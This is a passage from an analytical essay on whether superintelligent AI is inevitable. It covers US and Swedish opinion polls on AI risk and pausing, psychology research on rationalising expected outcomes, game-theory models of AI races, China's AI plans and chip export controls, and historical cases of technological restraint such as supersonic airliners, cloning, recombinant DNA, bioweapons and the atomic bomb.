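Swedes were more doubtful. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part, and 1,026 answered online or on paper between 24 June and 21 October 2024. Only 33.9% thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. A smaller share, 28.4%, thought it would lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans, and those who did tended to expect this to take more than 20 years. The two results are compatible, because a superintelligence could escape human control without being able to do some physical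 jobs, such as repairing a boiler.

The gap between the two countries is hard to interpret because the Swedish survey took place a year earlier and asked only about machines beyond human control. American respondents could expect superhuman AI while still expecting people to stay in charge of it.

### Slowing down or stopping

In the Future of Life Institute's most quoted result, 73% of Americans support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, while 12% oppose strong regulation. The institute is an advocacy group with an interest in publicising such a figure, but pollsters who don't share its cause have since found much the same views.

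Quinnipiac University published its national poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 September 2026, soon after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. In it, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

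The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from a random-sample panel between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

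Support for stopping AI development altogether depends on what other options a poll offers. In a Bryson Gillette poll, 64% favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven, and in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 69% supported a six-month pause. But when Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American companies should do, only 30% chose stopping the development of powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports, from the network's own September poll, that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

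So a majority will accept a pause, but many of them would prefer a slowdown. This is consistent with the finding that 64% would delay or forbid superhuman AI, because someone can want companies to keep improving today's AI more slowly and still not want them to build AI that surpasses everyone.

Questions that ask only whether people support an idea tend to overstate how firmly they support it. The Sentience Institute found that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI, but 37% opposed it when asked whether they opposed it, which adds up to 108%. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the people who knew least about AI liked heavy regulation and an immediate pause best, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, another group that favours regulation, may also overstate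 support. It found that 82% agreed that companies should hold off building AI that outsmarts people until they have demonstrated a way to control it, but it asked respondents only to agree or disagree.

Asking people to choose between two policies is a better test, and most still choose restraint. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of about 1,000 registered voters, about eight in ten chose careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of China.

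### What has changed since 2023

Many pollsters have asked whether AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans said so in February 2026. The last column below leaves out people who weren't sure.

| | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
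| Sentience Institute, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported | about 65% |

Opinion probably hardened after 2023, but the apparent fall during 2026 more likely reflects differences in method than a real change in opinion. Pollsters who repeat their own questions give a more reliable picture. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and 53% in September. The big shift therefore came before the autumn's warnings about rogue agents.

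People became more negative without feeling better informed. In both earlier waves, the Quinnipiac University Poll also asked how much people thought they knew about AI, and the share answering "a great deal" or "a good amount" fell from 47% to 45%. Emotions seem to have changed more. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

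Semafor, citing polling by Bentley University and Gallup, reports that public attitudes toward AI improved for two years before worsening. Nearly four in ten respondents now say AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

Party differences may be growing too. In a poll taken from 29 May to 1 June 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, AP-NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. President Trump had by then publicly opposed slowing down, which may have swayed some of his supporters, although polls from two pollsters who asked different questions can't establish that.

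### Whether people feel they have a choice

Bryson Gillette says its respondents see development as inevitable. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* likewise concludes that Americans see AI's expansion as "all but inevitable". Both conclusions go further than their evidence, because people can expect companies to build something and still think a law could stop them.

The people who thought something would prevent superhuman AI included both those who expected the technology to fall short and those who expected governments to step in. Only the second group was predicting a successful choice, so the combined category also doesn't show whether the public thinks it has one.

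The polls do show that many people lack faith in those who would have to act. An earlier Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, barely changed since 2023. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people seem to believe that the world could control AI but that the people in charge won't do it.

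Interviews show how differently people react to AI's progress. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared for his job and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, also thought that AI would keep progressing once started, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me." Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, refused to accept that America must do something merely because China is doing it.

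Theusch and Opp have similar expectations but feel quite differently about them. Did believing that AI is unstoppable help Opp accept it, or would she have been relaxed about it anyway?

### Rationalising what seems certain

Psychologists have found that people sometimes like an outcome more because they expect it. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave a questionnaire to 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party shortly before the 2000 presidential election. Different versions described a win by George W. Bush or Al Gore as more or less likely. Partisans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if he was from the other party. People with no party did not show this pattern.

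A second study asked 203 students about possible rises and cuts in tuition fees. They disliked a rise less when it seemed more likely, and wanted a cut less when it seemed unlikely. In both studies the effect appeared only where people had something at stake. The explanation is that people can relieve the discomfort of being stuck with a bad outcome by deciding it isn't so bad.

Older research suggests the opposite, that people often resent threats to their freedom and want a forbidden thing more. Psychologists call this reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons examined when each response occurs. Participants read about a proposal to lower speed limits in cities. One group learned that the change would definitely happen, and another that it would very probably happen but might still fail. A control group read nothing about the proposal's chances.

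People who thought the lower limit was certain viewed it more favourably than the control group did, while people who thought it was only very likely viewed it less favourably. In a second experiment, about restrictions on using mobile phones while driving, people placed less value on the lost freedom when the restriction was certain and more when there was a small chance of avoiding it.

Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) looked for rationalisation outside the laboratory. It compared attitudes just before and just after a change took effect, in cases that included San Francisco's restrictions on selling bottled water and Donald Trump's first inauguration. People viewed the change more favourably once it was in force, even though they had known for some time that it was coming. People may therefore come to accept a change mainly after it happens. If so, opposition to superintelligence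 today is weak evidence of how people would feel once they had to live with it.

These findings may not apply to superintelligence. The experiments concern modest, familiar changes with a known date and a clear decision-maker, and a higher tuition bill is easier to accept than the loss of human control. Most of the evidence also comes from small groups. Kay and colleagues divided their 288 participants by both party and questionnaire version, so each comparison includes fairly few people.

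### Setting the experiments beside the polls

Many people expect superhuman AI but object to developing it, which suggests that expecting it doesn't usually lead people to approve of it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI, and 64% thought nobody should develop it, either at all or until it is proven safe. Those shares add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents must hold both views. That is nearly half of everyone who expected superhuman AI, and the true overlap could be much larger.

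Groups that were more likely to expect superhuman AI were also more cautious about it. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on whether they could tell what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 77% expected superhuman AI and 72% wanted it delayed or forbidden, compared with 54% and 49% of those with low scores. People over 55 were more likely than younger adults to expect it and to object to it.

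The pattern is similar in Sweden. Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped respondents by their answers. The largest group was optimistic, and only 11% of its members expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In a second group, 65% expected it, and large majorities also expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy. The groups differ partly because the researchers used those same answers to form them.

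But a cross-sectional poll, in which each person is questioned once, can't show what caused what. Knowing more about AI might make people both expect more from it and fear it more. Fear might make superhuman AI seem closer. Even if belief in inevitability did soften opposition a little, the much larger differences between well-informed and poorly informed people could hide the effect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds (2025)*, which uses the Sentience Institute's 2023 data to relate trust and perceived risk to support for slowing AI, has the same limitation. It can show who supports restrictions, but not whether that support would change if their beliefs did.

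The results also fit what Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons would predict if people see superhuman AI as likely but not certain. On that reading, opposition is strong partly because people still think superhuman AI can be avoided, and convincing them that it can't would weaken their opposition. A simpler reading is that people dislike a technology they consider dangerous, however likely they think it is. Deciding between these readings would take an experiment in which researchers tell similar groups different things about whether anyone can stop superintelligence, then measure what they want.

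A poll would also need to measure what people do, because resignation is different from approval. Theusch doesn't like self-driving trucks, but he sees no point in trying to stop them. A poll that records only what people want would count him as an opponent of fast AI development and miss that he has given up.

Research on climate change has studied this kind of fatalism more directly. In *Unstoppable Climate Change?* (2019), Mayer and Smith found that people in several countries who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to pay to limit it or to change their own behaviour. This evidence also comes from surveys, so people who already preferred not to pay may have adopted a belief that excuses them.

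*Wired to fail?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment designed to avoid this problem. One group reads that evolution has left humans badly equipped for distant, abstract threats, which makes inaction on the climate look natural and unavoidable. A second group reads about successful climate campaigns, and a third reads something unrelated. The experiment compares the groups' fatalism, their faith in collective action, their support for climate policies and what they intend to do themselves.

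## Would someone else build it anyway?

People in AI who call superintelligence inevitable usually mean that they could stop, but that stopping would change nothing because a competitor, a foreign government or some later inventor would carry on. How true that is depends on who those others are, what they want and what they would need to build it.

### The case for inevitability

The most general argument predates the current boom. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, under which people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Better instruments and understanding keep making neglected technologies easier to develop, until "even a tiny effort will succeed". If the conjecture is right and superintelligence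 is physically possible, a single lapse in a ban would be enough for someone to build it.

Bostrom also described how the conjecture could be false. Some technologies may be possible in principle but too hard to develop, however much effort people make. Or people might never develop something they could have developed, even though research on everything else continues. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an exception of the second kind, so the conjecture assumes without argument that no such ban will last. It also sets no date, so at most it shows that superintelligence will come eventually.

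The race argument for moving quickly is that a lab that pauses loses customers, staff and investors to labs that don't, and one of them releases a similar model a few months later. Governments reason the same way about each other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". When Altman testified to the Senate in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. A commission that advises Congress had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

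These two versions of the race argument have very different implications. If competition between companies were the whole problem, a law binding all of them would solve it, and many of their employees would be relieved. The usual argument against such a law is rivalry with China.

Labs also have a financial reason to keep building. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A lab that stopped improving its models would soon be charging for something people could get free. Even a company with no interest in superintelligence therefore has to keep improving its models to pay for its data centres.

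Falling costs may be the hardest argument to answer, because they bring in people who aren't racing yet. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had put the fall at five- to tenfold. Both figures are for running models, and making that cheaper mainly adds users. But training is getting cheaper too. If algorithms improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about 4.5-fold a year. Suppose the first superintelligence cost $100 billion to train. Three years later a similar one would cost about $1 billion. Dozens of companies and most governments could afford that, and an agreement among today's leading labs would not bind them.

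If algorithmic progress depends on growing supplies of computing power, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a halt at the frontier would also slow down the people catching up. Algorithmic progress would slow to about 1.3-fold a year once spending stopped growing, and the same hundredfold fall in cost would take seven years instead of three. It would take longer still if governments restricted the research or labs stopped publishing it.

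### The race as a game

A simple game shows when the race argument works. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to race or hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both hold back they get 6 each, and if both race they get 5 each. But if either player races, there is a disaster with probability *p*, and then everyone gets 0. The numbers are illustrative. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

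| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 6 | 2 × (1 − *p*) |
| Player races | 10 × (1 − *p*) | 5 × (1 − *p*) |

If the rival races, racing is always better, because 5 times any positive amount is more than 2 times the same amount. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 10 × (1 − *p*) is more than 6, that is, when *p* is below 0.4.

Below that threshold, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had. At *p* = 0.3, each gets 3.5 instead of 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because racing is still the better choice for a player who is certain that the rival will hold back.

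Above 0.4 the game changes. There are now two stable outcomes: if both players hold back, neither wants to switch, and if both race, neither wants to switch. The right choice depends on what each expects of the other. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back, and take *p* = 0.5:

- Holding back is worth 6*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*), or 1 + 5*q*.
- Racing is worth 5*q* + 2.5 × (1 − *q*), or 2.5 + 2.5*q*.

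Holding back is better only if *q* is above 0.6. In general, *q* must exceed 3(1 − *p*) / (7*p* − 1). The required confidence therefore falls from 60% to about 38% when *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and to 13% when *p* reaches 0.8.

The case for racing therefore depends on "they'll build it anyway" only when the danger is above the threshold. Below it, racing is the better choice even if the other player won't race. Above it, the prediction helps to fulfil itself: if two frightened players are each persuaded that the other will certainly race, both will correctly decide to race, and they will get 2.5 each instead of 6.

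Above the threshold, reassurance that the rival will hold back may be enough to sustain restraint, but below it somebody has to change the payoffs. At *p* = 0.2, racing against a rival that holds back yields 8 instead of 6, so a penalty of more than 2 would remove the temptation to race. If cheating had only a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

Players who disagree about the danger are worse off than players in the symmetrical game. A player who puts *p* at 0.2 will race regardless of what others do. A rival who puts it at 0.6 would prefer that nobody raced, but races too because the first player will. The more optimistic player's estimate therefore determines what both do. This strengthens the race argument, and it also makes evidence about the danger valuable even to people who already believe in it.

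*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reports that the median machine learning researcher gives AI a 5% to 10% chance of destroying humanity. As an estimate of *p*, that is well below the threshold of 0.4. But the threshold depends heavily on how bad a disaster is. The scale above makes human extinction only two points worse than coming second, and few people believe that. If extinction scored −90 instead of 0, racing against a rival that holds back would be the better choice only when *p* was below 4%, and the typical researcher's estimate is higher than that.

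Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that winning the race would be worth so much. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, the others have a motive to attack before it arrives, and states have gone to war before because they feared a decisive shift in power. At *p* = 0.2, a one-in-four chance of an equally disastrous war would cut the value of racing alone from 8 to 6, no better than mutual restraint. Spies might also steal the winner's lead. But Rendall and colleagues also see reasons why states might not attack, mainly that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

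### Verification, repetition and more players

Each player in this game chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. If each could check that the other had stopped, *q* would rise towards 1, and above the threshold neither would need any further guarantee. They could also slow down in small steps, each watching for the other to follow.

Repeated play can make restraint worthwhile even when the danger is low. Suppose there is no risk of disaster, and two players meet again and again, each threatening to race forever if the other ever does. A player who cheats gains 4 once and loses 1 in every later round, so holding back is the better choice if each round counts for at least 80% as much as the one before. Labs do meet repeatedly, with every new model. But if one round produces a superintelligence that settles everything, the winner can't be punished in a later round, and a player who expects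 that has a reason to cheat just before it.

Restraint gets harder as the number of labs grows. If a lab will hold back only when it is at least 60% confident that all its rivals will too, and it has four rivals who decide independently, it must be about 88% confident in each. With nine rivals, it must be almost 95% confident in each. This is the best reason to act while few companies can train frontier models.

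The game also assumes that joining a race adds nothing to the danger. If two racers are more reckless than one, that assumption is wrong, and staying out may be the better reply even to a rival who races. With the payoffs above, if one racer brings a 20% risk, a second would have to raise it above 68% for staying out to be better. If being left behind were worth 4 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 36%. So the choice depends a good deal on how bad it would be for the other side to win.

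Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model that recklessness in *Racing to the Precipice*. Every team in their model has to race. Each has a randomly assigned level of skill, between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

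When *n* teams know nobody's skill, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and nobody cuts corners if that comes to 1 or more. The table uses the model's formulas with μ set to 1.

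| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

These are the chances of disaster. More teams raise the risk here, and less enmity lowers it. Raising μ, so that skill matters more than risk-taking, also lowers it. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know the least, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for verification. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a rival had stopped training without revealing how good its models are, but evidence of one tends to reveal the other.

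### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, thinks people invoke the race argument too quickly. In one of her games, there is a 50% chance of doom if anybody builds, and each player should do whatever the other does, as in the game above when the danger is high. She then presents a model in which players divide their effort between capability and safety, and one side's safety work partly protects the other.

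In her example, the opponent puts everything into speed. Misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player who works only on safety cuts their chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half of that safety work also benefits the opponent. Working only on safety is still the best policy, because getting the likely winner halfway to safety is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with no safety work.

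Grace invented the numbers in her example, and she claims only that the answer is far from obvious. The example also assumes that the opponent would use the research. A lab in a hurry may ignore it, or may lock in values that the safer lab would hate. Grace has a friend raise these objections, and she concludes that the question needs arithmetic. Whether to build I. J. Good's machine first or avoid building it might depend on the model's settings.

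She also disputes that technology follows a fixed path, since profit and need don't always drive it forward. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould could kill bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide.

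Scott Alexander had objected that a campaign for caution mostly slows the most cautious people, reaching the United States before China and friendly labs before reckless ones. Grace answers that this is a problem for only one group, not for everyone. If America would slow down if not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do. That is logically sound, but it requires someone in Beijing to want to make the proposal.

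### What China is after

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, calls the story of a US–China race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The phrase appears in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors on how American companies have used that story. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that Altman had been making a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who now rejects talk of inevitability, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

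None of this makes the story false, since people can profit from a true warning. The evidence about China matters more. Its main national plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about putting AI to use across industry and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state project would probably require. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

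In a transcript that spread online in July 2026, however, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, answered investors' questions for nearly four hours. He said AGI was DeepSeek's only main line of work and everything else was a by-product. ifeng Finance, a Chinese news site, published his road map, which goes from agents to models that keep learning, then to AI that improves itself, then to AI that helps people develop still better AI, and finally to robots. He called this a gradual singularity.

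DeepSeek didn't confirm that the transcript was genuine, according to Feng (2026) in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* cites a Chinese newspaper's report that an institution involved in the investment had verified at least part of the account. The main point doesn't depend on the leak, because Jiang (2026) had reported a month earlier, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that Liang repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI.

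The state has a stake in this too. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026), a report in a Hangzhou newspaper, lists China's national AI fund among the investors in a first round of more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan. The whole round equals about nine days of Amazon's capital spending, so it is too small to be compared to the Manhattan Project. But it does show that official plans are a poor guide to what China's best labs are trying to build.

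Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is therefore strong against the claim that China is forcing America to race, but less reassuring about what would happen if America stopped alone. Liang talks of cutting the gap with American models to six months, or even three. If America stopped, a lab that close behind could take the lead within a year without any change of policy in Beijing, and the Chinese government might then take more interest. The evidence does indicate that there is still time to ask China to agree to limits on superintelligence. A government that regards AI as a kind of electricity has less to give up by agreeing than one whose security strategy depends on building superintelligence first.

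### Chips as a point of control

Liang also said that only a lack of computing power keeps DeepSeek from training bigger models, which he believes work better. He thinks China has enough talent but too few resources. After his remarks about relying on Nvidia chips went viral, DeepSeek suspended its next funding round, as Stanciuc reported in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (2026).

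The most advanced chips depend on a small number of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, a few firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States and its allies can therefore limit who gets the chips, and since 2022 the US government has restricted China's access to them.

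The effect is large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's (880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million). Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

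Smuggling memory to Huawei wouldn't close a gap of that size. Memory is Huawei's bottleneck, but even if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. That calculation leaves out finished Nvidia machines, which Chinese companies can smuggle in or rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless suppliers have to identify their customers.

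Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China in a year would provide more AI computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. It would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. If the US government allowed such sales, it would contribute to the Chinese progress that it might then cite as a reason not to slow down.

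Distillation is another way around the chip shortage. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers and gains much of that model's ability without paying for the research. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. Because the method needs a stronger model to copy, it helps followers stay close to the leaders but would help them much less to keep advancing if the leaders stopped.

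The more serious weakness of chip controls is that they don't stop algorithms from improving. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a lab with 25 times less computing power can match today's frontier in about three years with the chips it already has. Chip controls therefore work only temporarily. To make a limit last, governments would have to keep lowering the amount of computing power that triggers it as algorithms improved, until they were regulating ordinary machines. They would also have to apply the limit at home. So far Washington has used chip controls to keep America ahead, which does nothing to slow America itself, the country most likely to build superintelligence first.

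### Five technologies people tried to hold back

Grace lists a dozen technologies that people have slowed down or left alone over safety or ethics. Most would not have given anyone a decisive lead over a rival, so they are easy cases for restraint. The five below vary in how much anyone stood to gain.

The US government began funding a supersonic airliner in 1963, when Britain and France were already working on Concorde and the Soviet Union on the Tu-144. Supporters warned that cancelling it would hand the market to foreign competitors, an argument very like the one now made about AI. Congress cancelled it in 1971, and the other countries went ahead and lost a great deal of money. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Restraint held because the aircraft was loud, used too much fuel and needed public money that voters could refuse.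 The economics of AI are different, since customers already pay enormous sums for it. Still, the case shows that "someone else will build it" can be true and still be a bad reason to build it. In 2025 Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on civil supersonic flight over land, much as the completion conjecture would lead one to expect.

Human cloning has stayed off limits for longer than most people predicted when Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. Dozens of countries have banned it, and although there is no binding global treaty or US federal ban, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. Lack of skill is probably not the whole reason, because Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. That year another Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and a court later sent him to prison. Grace argues that countries have converged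 on caution here even though cloning and genetic manipulation might make them more competitive. But any advantage would take at least 20 years to appear, because the children would have to grow up first. Restraint also holds because hardly anybody wants such children, many attempts would end in miscarriage or illness, and the public is disgusted. Superintelligence, by contrast, has eager buyers and would bring returns quickly.

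The biologists who could first splice DNA between species were closer to today's AI researchers. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments until they understood the risks. The moratorium held for about seven months, until some 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated danger. It worked because the field was small, its members knew one another, and most American laboratories depended on one public funder, which soon made the rules a condition of its grants. There was also hardly any industry to object, since Genentech, the first big company in the field, wasn't founded until 1976. The scientists gave up very little, because they expected to resume their experiments, and regulators loosened the rules within a few years as the fears faded. AI also has a small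 number of leading groups and worried insiders, but it no longer has a single main funder or a lack of commercial interests, and the time for a similar agreement may have been a decade ago.

The history of biological weapons supports the race argument. Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat and admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty failed because laboratories are easy to hide and much of the work looks like medical research. A dangerous AI training run also resembles a harmless one, but a data centre that draws as much power as a city is harder to hide than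 a laboratory.

Yet America did not restart its biological weapons programme, and came to no evident harm. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its generals had never had much confidence in biological ones. In the terms of the game, falling behind would do little harm, so a rival's cheating was no reason to race. Whether the same is true of AI depends on whether coming second in the race to superintelligence would be survivable, and nobody knows.

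The atomic bomb is the clearest failure of restraint. Leo Szilard and other physicists urged America to act in 1939 because they feared, mistakenly, that Germany would build a bomb first. German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb was too far off to affect the war, and they never built a programme on the American scale. Allied investigators had discovered this by late 1944. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but the other scientists continued, even after Germany surrendered. The United States then used the bomb on Japan, which had never been the reason for building it. A project started to beat a rival can continue after the rival drops out, once thousands of people and billions of dollars are committed to it.

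Even so, people slowed the bomb's spread, both before it was built and afterward. In 1940, Szilard persuaded physicists in America to withhold results, including measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German researchers, relying on a misleading measurement of their own, turned to scarce heavy water instead. Kennedy later feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them now. Inspections, security guarantees and the difficulty of making enriched uranium or plutonium were the main reasons the number stayed low, though by then two countries had already built arsenals large enough to destroy each other.

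Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because few can make them and large quantities are hard to hide. But companies buy AI chips by the million, while hardly anyone needs weapons-grade uranium for ordinary business. Nuclear inspectors can often raise the alarm just by finding the material. Finding AI chips would be routine, so inspectors would have to work out what the chips were computing.

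## Does calling it inevitable help make it happen?

A prediction about people can change what they do, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Merton (1948) defined the term as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. He illustrated this with an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, no bank can pay everybody at once, and within two days the bank is insolvent.

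Another of his examples, closer to AI, is of two countries that become convinced war between them is inevitable. Each arms itself in what it considers self-defence, the other takes this as a threat, and the stockpiles grow until the expectation of war helps to cause one. Labs or governments that race only because they expect their rivals to race are in much the same position.

Merton also noticed that the prophet will point to what happened as proof of having been right from the start. If someone builds superintelligence, people who called it inevitable will no doubt do the same. But its arrival would not prove that nobody could have stopped it.

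Many beliefs come true without causing the outcome, so Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. First, a different belief would have led to a different outcome. This rules out a bank that was already insolvent and would have failed whatever its depositors thought. Second, at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening and think their belief simply reflects the facts. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know it's only a convention, so this doesn't meet Biggs's second condition.

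The first condition is hard to check because we can't compare our world with an identical one where people don't believe superintelligence is inevitable. In a classroom, experimenters can tell teachers that some randomly chosen pupils have unusual promise and then see whether those pupils do better. Economic historians use a less direct method to study bank failures. They check whether a bank's finances and outside shocks predicted its collapse, and suspect a panic only where they didn't. The equivalent for AI is to ask how much companies would have spent for ordinary commercial reasons.

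### How a promise becomes an obligation

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that people in technology turn promises into requirements. A researcher promises that an invention will do something valuable, sponsors provide money with targets attached, and missing a target then looks like falling behind. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that this matters most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful and investors have to keep paying. Researchers now call this field the sociology of expectations, as in the title of a 2006 editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

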